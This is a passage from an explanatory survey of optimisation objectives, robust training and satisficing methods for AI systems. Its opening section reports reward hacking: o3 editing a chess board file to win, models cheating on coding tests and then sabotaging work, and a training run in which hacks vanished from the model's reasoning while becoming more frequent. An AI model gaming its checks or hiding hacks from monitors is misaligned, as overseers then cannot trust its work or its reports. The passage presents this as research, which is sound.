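The experiment was clean because the researchers could compute the "true" score, which nobody can do for real human values. Later researchers tried averaging or combining several reward models, and stopping training early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places early stopping in a wider body of work on limiting how hard a system optimises. Meanwhile, AI companies increasingly trained models on tasks that a computer can mark, such as coding. These rewards do not depend on a rater's taste, but models learned to pass the tests without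 doing the tasks, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming.

In a chess experiment by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, OpenAI's o3 found a way to reach its stated goal that its users had not thought to forbid. The researchers told o3 to win against Stockfish, a chess engine it could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the figures from the final version of the experiment. In 88 per cent of its runs, o3 hacked the game's environment, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and it never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs. These rates are no guide to ordinary use, because an impossible task makes cheating more likely.

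In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out that researchers discovered most known cases of reward hacking only after the fact, in the most advanced systems, where controlled study is impractical. Çağatan and Zhao turned a classic set of small safety puzzles into text tasks and found specification gaming in both leading and mid-sized models.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested whether a model that learns to cheat in small ways goes on to cheat in large ones. Training on examples of hacks that did minor harm raised the rate of successful hacks that did serious harm from 28 to 78 per cent. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight from 23 to 50 per cent. The tasks were all synthetic and similar in structure, so the models may have learned a pattern specific to them.

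Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to hack coding tasks also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, this wider misbehaviour appeared consistently across all the Anthropic team's tests, and three remedies worked: preventing the hacks, varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the hack is allowed. Sid Black and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute then repeated the work with four openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The models consistently learned to hack, but wider misbehaviour appeared only in some tests and some runs, so reward hacking is the better established of the two effects.

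Black and colleagues also found that a penalty for moving too far from the original model, a standard part of training, led models to hack while writing reasoning that described an honest attempt. Google ran into a related problem by accident in a small training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

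If those signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run only by the words in the model's reasoning would have thought it had gone very well. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was not part of any model that Google released.

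Companies can reduce reward hacking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a measured rate of cheating is only a proxy for how often a model cheats. After Google's accident, it matters a great deal whether testers look for cheating in what a model writes or in what it does.

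### The case for a single number

These problems don't prove that a single objective is a mistake. A single number lets everyone see whether a system is improving, and a training algorithm needs a rule for when to accept a change that helps one goal and hurts another. If designers don't choose that rule explicitly, they may set it by accident.

If a person can rank any two outcomes, the rankings never form a circle, and tiny changes in an outcome do not cause sudden reversals, then some utility function represents all of that person's preferences. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a version of this in 1954. A council that consistently weighs fish against water bills is therefore acting as if it were maximising one number.

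David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that maximising a reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises its food, for example, has to see, remember where it buried its nuts, and deal with other squirrels. This thesis is about how abilities arise, so it could be true even of a system with a badly chosen reward. If it is true, such a reward is more dangerous, because the system pursuing it may be very capable.

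Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that a system should keep its different rewards separate, so that it can adapt to changes in people's priorities without relearning everything, and so that its designers can see the trade-offs. The reply is convincing about flexibility but less convincing about what a single number can express, since a system with several rewards still has to choose one action.

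The mathematical argument is weakest for groups. Suppose one council member ranks three plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. A strict lexicographic order, in which no saving on the bill can make up for any harm to the river, also fails Debreu's condition on sudden reversals, and no utility function can represent it when the saving and the harm can both vary continuously.

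Even when a utility function exists, the theorem gives little help in finding it. Neth notes that an AI system could obey all the axioms of rational choice and still kill everyone. Kloumann and Tygert (2020) make a similar point in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, using a function that equals 1 for whatever actually happens and 0 for everything else. Any behaviour maximises this function, so it is useless as a guide.

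Kloumann and Tygert also use a statistical result by Willard James and Charles Stein to show how odd a combined score can be. Suppose someone has one noisy measurement of each of three unrelated quantities, such as a town's rainfall, the price of wheat and the weight of a parcel, on scales that make the noise equal. The natural estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. But adjusting each estimate using the other two measurements always reduces the expected total of the squared errors. The rainfall estimate may still get worse, and a better estimate of wheat prices doesn't help the town's engineer, who needs to know the rainfall. Kloumann and Tygert accept that one number may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, but for systems that affect many people they prefer boundaries and quick corrections, as in a legal system.

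Using several measures does not prevent omissions either. A company that tracks tests, speed and cost separately will still neglect security if nobody thought to include it.

### Simon on both sides

Jemielniak, a management scholar, uses Simon's idea of bounded rationality to argue that AI often makes organisations less rational even as their predictions improve. Organisations often discover what they want only by acting, and faster computers do not change this. An optimising program starts with a fixed definition of the problem, and its precise scores discourage people from questioning that definition. Jemielniak cites welfare systems in the United States that refused homeless people who clearly qualified, because the forms required a fixed address.

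In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, a published reply from the same university, Aleksandra Przegalinska argues that Simon spent decades building AI and meant bounded rationality to apply to both computers and people. She also thinks that Jemielniak compares real programs with idealised managers. Human organisations ignore warnings too, as NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and people can at least inspect a formal rule and challenge it. The evidence is mixed on whether organisations question their goals more or less once they use AI.

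Jemielniak sees the health-care program as the normal result of optimising a proxy, while Przegalinska sees it as an argument for choosing better proxies and auditing them. Later work supports Przegalinska's view, because the bias fell by 84 per cent when Obermeyer's team and the program's maker replaced cost with a measure that also included patients' health. But the hospitals' records already contained that measure, and nobody had used it until outside researchers examined the program, which was by then choosing patients across the country.

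## Training models to meet a target when the data shift

Researchers prepare models for distribution shift, such as a drought after thirty wet years, in two main ways. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies Wald's worst-case rule to a region around the training data, while robust satisficing sets a threshold for the loss. Neither method corrects a loss that measures the wrong thing.

### Three training problems

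Specialists call ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the sample, empirical risk minimisation. Let $\hat P$ be the training distribution, which gives every example in the sample equal weight, and let $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,z)]$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on examples $z$ from a distribution $P$. Ordinary training then solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell(\theta,z)]$$

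An engineer who uses DRO first chooses a radius $r$, the largest shift to prepare for, and then minimises the worst average loss within it:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P:\, d(P,\hat P)\le r} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,z)]$$

Here $d$ is a distance between distributions. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount the examples of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If each day's demand for water is 3 units higher than before, the distance between the old and new distributions is 3.

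In 2023 Daniel Zhuoyu Long, Melvyn Sim and Minglong Zhou published a model of robust satisficing that needs no radius. The engineer chooses a threshold $\tau$ for the average loss and then looks for the smallest $k \ge 0$ for which some model satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,z)] - \tau \;\le\; k\, d(P,\hat P) \quad \text{for every } P$$

The number $k$ is the fragility. On the training data, the distance is zero, so the average loss must not exceed $\tau$. On shifted data, it may exceed $\tau$ by at most $k$ for each unit of distance. If $\tau$ is 10 and $k$ is 2, a shift of 3 units can raise the average loss to at most 16. A higher threshold $\tau$ usually allows a lower fragility.

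This differs from RDM, which usually counts the futures in which a strategy meets its target. Suppose the town wants to keep its yearly water costs at or below $10 million and compares two reservoir programs in three changed climates. Both programs meet the target on the training data.

| Distance from the training data | Cost with program A, $ million | Cost with program B, $ million |
|---|---|---|
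| 1 | 9 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 30 | 18 |

Program A passes in two of the three climates and B passes in none, so A ranks higher by count. But A overshoots by 20 at a distance of 4, which gives it a fragility of 5, while B never overshoots by more than 2 per unit of distance. B therefore ranks higher under the Long–Sim–Zhou model. Listing a climate twice would change the count but not the fragility, which depends only on the worst ratio.

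The Long–Sim–Zhou model also measures distance from the training data, much as info-gap starts from a best estimate, and it tolerates larger overshoots at greater distances. An overshoot of 20 at a distance of 10 counts as no worse than an overshoot of 2 at a distance of 1. This makes the model more suitable for keeping to a budget than for managing a reservoir that must not run dry.

### What each method guarantees after a shift

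Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived error bounds for all three methods. They measure a model's error as its average loss after the shift minus the lowest average loss that any available model could achieve there. They assume that both the data and the loss have limits, and that moving an example by one unit changes its loss by at most $L$. If $D$ is the distance between the distributions before and after the shift, then with high probability the error is at most

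$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary training:}\quad & L D + G + S_1\\
\text{DRO:}\quad & L\max(D-r,\,0) + \Lambda_r + G + S_2\\
\text{satisficing:}\quad & k D + \varepsilon + G + S_3
\end{aligned}$$

The first term in each line is the shift term. $G$ is the lowest achievable loss before the shift minus the lowest achievable loss after it, and is the same for every method. The $S$ terms account for chance variation in the sample, and quadrupling the data halves them.

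Suppose $L = 10$, $r = 0.3$ and $k = 4$. The shift terms are then:

| Method | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 | 10 |
| DRO | 0 | 7 |
| Satisficing | 0.8 | 4 |

DRO's shift term counts only the part of the shift that exceeds its radius. Satisficing counts the whole shift but reduces how much each unit adds to the term. With these settings, DRO has the smaller shift term for shifts up to 0.5, and satisficing has the smaller one for larger shifts.

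However, both methods have a penalty that ordinary training does not. For DRO the penalty is $\Lambda_r$, the most that the average loss of the best pre-shift model could rise within the radius. It can be as large as $Lr$, which is 3 here. At a shift of 1.0, DRO's two terms could therefore add up to 10, the same as for ordinary training. At a shift of 0.2, they could add up to 3, compared with 2 for ordinary training. DRO has the better guarantee only if the worst case within the radius is milder than $L$ alone would suggest, or if the sampling terms make up the difference.

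For satisficing, the penalty is $\varepsilon$, the amount by which the threshold exceeds the lowest average loss on the sample. Sampling error aside, satisficing has a better guarantee than ordinary training if $\varepsilon$ is below $(L-k)D$, which is 1.2 for the small shift and 6 for the large one. Raising the threshold lowers $k$ but increases $\varepsilon$, so an engineer who expects hardly any shift should keep the threshold low.

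Li and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one adjustable number, $x$, between 0 and 1, and a loss of $|1-xz|$. Every training example is $z = 1$. Ordinary training picks $x = 1$, which has no loss on these data. DRO picks the same model for any radius below 1, although its bound looks different. Satisficing with $\varepsilon = 0.6$ picks $x = 0.4$. If the examples later move to 2, the ordinary model's loss is 1 and the satisficing model's is 0.2. If they stay at 1, the losses are 0 and 0.6, respectively.

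An earlier analysis, *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024), also described the method as trading some performance on the training data for robustness. But its bound only loosened as the threshold rose, so it could not show what an engineer gains from a higher threshold. The bound also required far more data, since halving the sampling error with ten-dimensional examples took about 1,000 times as many examples.

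All these bounds are guarantees rather than predictions of performance. For a large neural network, $L$ may be so high that the guarantee is useless, even if the model performs well under the shift.

### Knowing the size or the direction of the shift

No method can prepare a model for every possible shift, and the training data alone do not show which shift will occur. Li and colleagues therefore gave distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and satisficing the same partial information and compared the results.

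If engineers know how large the shift will be but not its direction, they can set DRO's radius to that size, which removes the shift term from its bound. For satisficing, they must convert the size into a threshold. Li and colleagues use the worst loss the ordinary model could have under a shift of that size. The two penalties are then about equal, but satisficing keeps a shift term of $kD$, so DRO has the better bound.

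Now suppose the engineers know the direction, for example that demand will rise, but have to guess the size. They set DRO's radius to the guess, and set the threshold to the loss that the ordinary model would suffer if the guess were right. DRO still prepares for shifts in every direction within the radius, so its penalty is usually larger. Satisficing also has the smaller shift term if

$$\frac{\text{guessed size}}{\text{true size}} \le 1 - \frac{k}{L}$$

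With $k = 4$ and $L = 10$, the guess must be at most 60 per cent of the true size. If the guess is right or too high, DRO's shift term is zero, and either method may have the better total. DRO also regains its advantage if the shift goes in the most damaging direction, unless the guess is much too low.

Simulation results were mostly consistent with this. In one simulation, a shop stocks two products with an average demand of 50 each. Each unit short costs 3 for one product and 5 for the other, and each unsold unit costs 1. Li and colleagues tried 500 random directions for each size of shift, with the size known. DRO generally had lower losses than satisficing, which did worse overall than ordinary training and fell further behind as the shift grew. The satisficing threshold, which was based on the worst case, was evidently too loose.

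When the direction was known, the result depended on which product's demand rose. Both robust methods tend to stock more of the product that is expensive to run out of. If demand rose mainly for that product and the guess was much too low, both beat ordinary training, and satisficing could beat DRO. If demand rose mainly for the other product, the extra stock was of the wrong product, and satisficing's results quickly got worse as the guess increased.

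In another simulation, ten shops ordered stock in advance and could later move it between them or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Satisficing had the lowest costs when the guess was much too low and advance orders were cheap. When the guess was too high, DRO bought far too much stock if advance orders cost 5 per unit. At 20 per unit, it ordered more cautiously, while satisficing overspent.

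### Matching the threshold to the radius

Satisficing and DRO lead to the same solutions in many problems, although they look like different philosophies. Minglong Zhou and three colleagues proved this in 2025 for a class of convex problems, roughly those where mixing two options is never worse than the average of the two. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) proves a similar result for decisions based on a forecast, and its derivation shows why this happens.

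Take any model and consider its worst average loss within a radius $r$. Under standard conditions this equals the smallest value of

$$\tau + k r$$

among all pairs of $\tau$ and $k$ that satisfy the Long–Sim–Zhou constraint for that model. DRO therefore chooses $\tau$ and $k$ together to minimise this sum, while satisficing fixes $\tau$ and minimises $k$. Both search the same set of possibilities.

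One of Zhao and colleagues' examples can be read as a factory's decision about how much to produce. The factory makes $x$ units at a total cost of $x^2/2$ and expects to sell them at a price of 1. At that price it would earn most by making 1 unit, for a profit of 0.5. A manager who wants to guard against the price being up to 0.2 lower or higher than expected plans for a price of 0.8 and makes 0.8 units. Another manager insists on a profit of 0.48 at the expected price and wants the least fragile way to get it. When the price falls, profit falls by the same amount on every unit made, so the fragility equals the output. The smallest output that earns 0.48 is 0.8 units, so the second manager makes the same decision as the first.

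In this example, each radius $r$ between 0 and 1 matches a profit target of $(1-r^2)/2$. The fragility is also the rate at which the guaranteed profit falls as the radius is widened for more protection. At an output of 0.8, widening the radius from 0.2 to 0.21 lowers the guaranteed profit by about 0.008.

The claim that satisficing is an alternative to optimising is therefore weak for problems of this kind. Using the Long–Sim–Zhou model also means solving an optimisation problem, and for any threshold in the relevant range, worst-case optimisation would give the same answer at some radius. The methods differ in what the user must specify beforehand, and a manager may find it easier to name an acceptable loss than a plausible distance between two probability distributions.

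Zhao and colleagues' equivalence result requires a convex problem in which the uncertainty affects a single objective, and the equivalence can fail when several constraints are uncertain. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) gives an example with three options. The first has the best worst case for any radius up to 1, and the second has the best worst case for any larger radius. The satisficing model selects the third, which does not have the best worst case at any radius.

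DRO in effect minimises a weighted sum of ordinary loss and fragility, with the radius as the weight. It can therefore miss a compromise, just as weighted sums missed the town's reservoir. A neural network's loss is not a convex function of its parameters, so satisficing could be a real alternative to DRO for training neural networks, though these counterexamples do not show how often satisficing finds something useful.

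Even where worst-case optimisation and satisficing can produce the same solutions, people may choose different ones. Ma, Lu and Long (2026), in *From Optimization to Satisficing*, study a seller who does not know what buyers are willing to pay. Under both methods, the seller draws the price at random, and the pricing rule is the same if the radius and the revenue target satisfy a certain condition. When they did not, satisficing tended to sell more often to buyers who valued the product less. It earned the seller more when most buyers placed a low value on the product, or when plentiful data left little uncertainty. Worst-case optimisation earned more otherwise.

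*Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites studies in which satisficing generally did better than robust optimisation after the researchers had tuned both methods on held-back data. If both methods offer the same solutions, this advantage must come from the tuning or from approximations in the calculations.

### Learning by trial and error

In Bayesian optimisation, a program gathers its own data as it searches for good settings for an expensive process. It tries a few settings, fits a statistical model to the results and uses the model to decide what to try next. Artun Saday, Cahit Yıldırım and Cem Tekin applied robust satisficing to this method in 2023. In their problem, the results also depend on outside conditions, such as the weather, whose true distribution differs from the one the program assumes. At each step, the program picks the setting it estimates to be least fragile.

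Saday and colleagues judged the method partly by lenient regret, which counts only shortfalls below the threshold. Suppose the best possible result is 80, the threshold is 60 and three trials give 65, 58 and 70. Ordinary regret totals 47 and lenient regret totals 2. They proved that the average lenient regret per trial shrinks towards zero if the shift is small enough. For larger shifts, they proved a weaker guarantee that allows shortfalls in proportion to the shift.

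In 2025, Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin studied attacks on bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Here, an adversary alters the program's choice before it takes effect. One of the paper's two guarantees is that the average shortfall again shrinks towards zero, but this requires assumptions about the adversary and the threshold. The other requires no assumptions about the adversary, but allows a shortfall that grows with the size of the attacks. In experiments, the satisficing programs reached the threshold more reliably than robust optimisation did, especially when the robust optimiser had misjudged the strength of the attacks.

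A Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, lists the possible states of a system, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Those probabilities are usually estimates. A robust version is solved for the policy with the best worst-case return, but that return can be very low. Haolin Ruan and colleagues (2023) instead let the user set a target return and allowed a policy to fall short of it only in proportion to the error in the estimates. Their policies achieved targets well above the best worst-case return, with competitive average results. Exceeding that return in tests is easier than guaranteeing it, because a guarantee must also hold in conditions that the tests may never produce.

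### Using forecast errors as the distance

The distance between two distributions means little to most managers. Zhao and colleagues replace it with the size of a forecast's error, using a method called conformal prediction. An analyst sets aside some past cases, measures the forecast's error in each, and finds a limit that, say, 90 per cent of the errors fall within. With a small correction for sample size, the error in the next case will fall within that limit at least 90 per cent of the time, whatever forecasting model is used.

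A satisficing plan lets the cost exceed the target by at most $k$ for each unit of forecast error. If $k$ is 4 and 90 per cent of errors are no larger than 2, the cost will exceed the target by no more than 8 at least 90 per cent of the time. This guarantee covers the forecast's usual errors, but it can fail after a distribution shift because it assumes that new cases resemble the ones held back.

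Zhao and colleagues tested their methods on data from Dingdong Maicai, a Chinese online grocer, covering 50,000 shop-product pairs over 97 days. They planned a week of orders for 500 of them. They multiplied the real demand by random factors between 0.8 and 1.4 to imitate unexpected changes. The best version of robust optimisation, set to 90 per cent reliability, cost 7.7 per cent less than ordering straight from the forecast. The factors average 1.1, which probably favoured any method that orders extra stock.

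The researchers separately compared two versions of satisficing, one that measured distance from a current forecast and one that measured it from past demand. The forecast version could meet the target in more cases and had lower average costs at every target. But the researchers set the targets at 5 to 40 per cent above what a planner with perfect knowledge of demand would have spent, and no grocer knows that figure in advance.

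In a simpler test, a program had to buy the most valuable set of items within a budget. It earned 1,311 on average when it relied on the forecast alone, and between 1,291 and 1,311 when it used the conformal versions of robust optimisation, so protection lowered the average slightly or not at all.

### Combining language models

Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, use satisficing to choose the weights for an ensemble of eight language models, each with about 4 to 24 billion parameters. Each model gives a probability to every possible answer, and the ensemble averages these probabilities using the weights. The method does not retrain the models.

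The shift here is a change in how often each answer is correct. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of frequencies. The program works in rounds:

1. It calculates the ensemble's average loss on each class of answer.
2. It calculates the fragility from these losses and the threshold.
3. It gives the harder classes exponentially more importance. With a fragility of 0.2, a class whose loss is 0.2 higher than another's has its importance multiplied by 2.7 relative to the other.
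4. It finds the model weights that do best under this new emphasis, and returns to the first step until the weights settle.

The researchers tested the ensemble on SST-5, a dataset of film reviews rated for sentiment on a five-point scale, and TREC, a dataset of questions sorted into six types. They replaced a growing share of the test examples with examples from the class that was hardest for the models. In the comparison, "ordinary" means choosing the weights to minimise average loss, and "DRO" means minimising the loss on the worst class instead.

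| Test set | Share replaced by the hardest class | Satisficing | DRO | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 0% | 48.0% | 50.0% | 52.9% |
| SST-5 | 31% | 44.2% | 44.5% | 45.3% |
| SST-5 | 45% | 42.5% | 42.0% | 41.7% |
| SST-5 | 100% | 36.3% | 32.5% | 28.3% |
| TREC | 0% | 77.6% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| TREC | 100% | 72.0% | 69.9% | 67.1% |

On SST-5, satisficing is almost 5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary weights when the data don't shift, and 8 points more accurate when every review comes from the hardest class. It overtakes them only after a third or more of the reviews have changed. Its advantage also depends on a lenient threshold. When Cetinkaya and colleagues varied the threshold within its workable range of 0.65 to 0.94, satisficing overtook DRO under severe shift only above about 0.75.

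The test favoured the satisficing program, which gives extra weight to the classes with the highest loss, because the researchers shifted the data towards the class with the lowest accuracy. They also set the program's threshold close to the highest workable value but left the other methods at fixed settings. On SST-5, one of the eight models, gpt-oss-20b, did nearly as well by itself, scoring 48.8 per cent without a shift and 35.2 per cent under the most severe shift. Much of the program's benefit on SST-5 therefore seems to come from relying on a steady model.

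### Real shifts

Cetinkaya and colleagues also used two data sets with natural shifts. CivilComments contains online comments that a model must label as toxic or harmless, and the test measures accuracy on comments that mention different demographic groups. HuffPost contains news headlines that a model must sort by topic. The researchers chose the weights using headlines from 2012 to 2015 and tested them on headlines from 2016 to 2018.

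| Measure | Satisficing | DRO | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, all comments | 72.1% | 70.6% | 70.1% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 59.7% | 57.7% | 56.8% |
| HuffPost, all years | 78.8% | 76.3% | 78.1% |
| HuffPost, worst year | 77.2% | 75.6% | 76.8% |

Satisficing performs best on every measure, but its lead is much smaller than under the severe artificial shifts. On HuffPost it beats ordinary weights by less than a percentage point, and DRO does worse than both. The best single model reached 71.6 per cent on CivilComments and 78.2 per cent on HuffPost.

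Robust training has a mixed record in larger comparisons. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz (2021) tested many specialised methods on seven collections of images in which the style or setting changed between training and testing. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any of them. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues (2020) had better results with DRO when they told the program which groups to protect. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds in the training photographs appeared against water. On this and two other tasks, DRO with strong measures against overfitting raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 10 to 40 percentage points.

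The difference is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that robust methods need information about the coming shift. Sagawa's team knew which combinations of bird and background were rare, but someone training a model on today's headlines does not know how the news will change.

Tianyu Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 60,000 combinations of methods and settings on real shifts in tables of data, such as census records. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and tuning method mattered more than the radius. In most of these shifts, the relation between the inputs and the correct answer had changed, as it would if the town's residents began to use twice as much water at the same temperature. Many robust methods only give old examples new weights, which can't reveal that change.

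## AI systems that aim for a threshold instead of a maximum

Robust training does not correct a loss that measures the wrong thing, so some researchers have changed the system's goal from maximising a score to reaching a threshold. They hope this will make the system less likely to exploit faults in its objective.

### A limit on harm, with a stated probability

Suppose a company trains a program to predict job applicants' ability from their CV scores. Half the applicants are in a group with an average ability of 1, and half are in a group with an average of −1. Ability varies equally within each group, and each CV score is the applicant's ability plus the same amount of random noise. Among programs that fit a straight line to the data, the one with the smallest squared error multiplies the CV score by two-thirds. On average, it underrates the first group by a third of a point and overrates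 the second by the same amount. More data would not help, because this is the best straight line even with unlimited data.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to show that an accurate program can be unfair even when the data are plentiful and correct. The company could add a penalty for unfairness to the loss, but it would have to guess the penalty's weight. In the paper's simulations, halving the right weight left much more unfairness than the company wanted, and doubling it made the predictions less accurate than necessary.

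Thomas and colleagues let the user limit the unwanted behaviour directly. The learning algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $D$ is the training data, $a(D)$ is the program that algorithm $a$ produces from them, and $g$ is positive if that program exceeds the user's limit. The user also chooses $\delta$, the acceptable chance of this happening. If the data cannot support such an assurance, the algorithm returns no solution.

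The assurance comes from standard statistical bounds, such as Hoeffding's inequality. If a program does harm in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ fresh test cases, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true rate of harm is no higher than

$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, $\delta$ is 0.05, and a program does harm in 2 per cent of 1,000 cases. The bound is 5.9 per cent, so the algorithm rejects the program. With the same rate in 10,000 cases, the bound is 3.2 per cent and the program passes.

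In one test, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The constrained algorithms kept the two groups' average errors within 0.05 of each other, with a probability of about 95 per cent. In another test, on simulated patients with diabetes, a standard algorithm often proposed insulin doses that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, although its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The constrained algorithm never did so in 200 trials. It kept the existing treatment until it had enough evidence for a better one, which took three to six months of data.

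Thomas and colleagues also explain why robust optimisation does not solve the company's problem. A worst-case method can allow for uncertainty about future applicants, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for how much fairness. A limit on the gap between the groups is at least in units that the company understands. However, the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the data, so it can fail after a distribution shift, and it covers only the kinds of harm that the user thought to name.

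### Thresholds while a language model writes

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to language models. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. It leaves the model's parameters alone and changes how the model picks each token, the short piece of text that it adds at each step:

1. SITAlign takes ten candidates for the next token from the ordinary model.
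2. For each candidate, it has a model complete the response and scores the result with a separate reward model for each criterion.
3. It works out a multiplier for each threshold. The multiplier is zero if the response would pass anyway, and grows as the threshold becomes harder to meet.
4. It raises the probability of candidates with good scores, giving each criterion the weight of its multiplier.
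5. It draws a token from these new probabilities and starts again.

If $\pi_0(z)$ is the ordinary model's probability for token $z$, and $Q_i(z)$ is the expected score on criterion $i$ after choosing it, the new probability is proportional to

$$\pi_0(z)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \lambda_i Q_i(z)\Big)$$

The multipliers are $\lambda_i$, with $\lambda_1 = 1$ for the reward being maximised. A larger $\beta$ keeps the result closer to the ordinary model.

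Suppose two tokens are equally likely at first and $\beta$ is 1. One leads to a response with an expected helpfulness of 3 and harmlessness of −16, the other to one with 2 and −10. Without a threshold, SITAlign would choose the more helpful token 73 per cent of the time, for an average harmlessness of −14.4. To raise the average to a threshold of −12, it must choose that token only a third of the time, which requires a multiplier of about 0.28. Because the threshold applies to the average, SITAlign still picks the token with an expected harmlessness of −16, well below the threshold, a third of the time.

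The threshold of −12 comes from a pilot test in which Zephyr-7B-β, a small open model, answered prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety research. A reward model scored the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of those scoring at least −12 to be harmless. This supports the idea that a higher score adds little beyond some point, though a failure rate near one in ten would hardly be acceptable in a public chatbot.

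In the main experiment, with the same model and dataset, GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the ordinary model's. SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness (the share of its answers judged at least as helpful as the ordinary model's) was 22.3 per cent higher than that of MOD, which maximises a weighted sum of rewards. MOD did better on harmlessness, so part of SITAlign's gain came from accepting less harmlessness. The researchers had set the harmlessness threshold at a win-tie rate of 50 per cent, which allows up to half of SITAlign's answers to be more harmful than the ordinary model's.

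SITAlign still maximises one reward, and it relies on learned scores for every reward, including those with thresholds. A harmful answer can therefore pass the harmlessness threshold if the harmlessness model scores it too highly. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether thresholds reduce reward over-optimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising after the true value has begun to fall.

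### Aiming for a target

If a threshold sets only a minimum, a system can overshoot it by any amount. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that do not maximise any reward. The user gives the agent an aspiration set, which is a range of acceptable values for the expected total of each measure. One example in the paper is an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, for at most €1 each.

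Suppose the town wants an agent to buy an expected total of 10 units of water over two days. On the first day the agent can order either 4 units or 12, and on the second it can add up to 4 more. A small first order therefore leads to a total between 4 and 8, and a large one to a total between 12 and 16. Neither can produce 10. The agent can aim for 8 after a small order and 12 after a large one, and choose between them with equal probability:

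$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 12 = 10$$

Its target for the second day is 4 more units if it draws the small order and zero if it draws the large one. At every step, the agent works out which totals each action can still lead to, gives each action a target within that range, and chooses probabilities that make the targets average out correctly.

The full range of achievable totals is difficult to calculate when there are several measures, so Dima and colleagues approximate it using a few reference policies. For two measures, such as water and cost, three policies are enough. Their expected results form the corners of a triangle, and the agent can achieve any point inside it. If the user's aspiration set overlaps the triangle, the algorithm is certain to meet it, provided that the agent's model of the world is correct and finite and the agent never returns to an earlier state.

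Meeting an average is a weak requirement. An agent that could order 100 units would also meet the town's target by ordering them with a probability of 10 per cent and otherwise buying nothing. Because many policies meet the same target, the designer can add criteria for choosing among them, and Dima and colleagues discuss several that favour cautious behaviour. A maximiser leaves little room for such criteria, since usually only one or a few policies achieve the maximum. The safety of an aspiration-based agent depends heavily on the added criteria, which the guarantee does not cover.

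### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another way to limit optimisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes a maximiser that is assigned to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantiliser, starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as those human experts would take. It ranks these actions by the proxy objective and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

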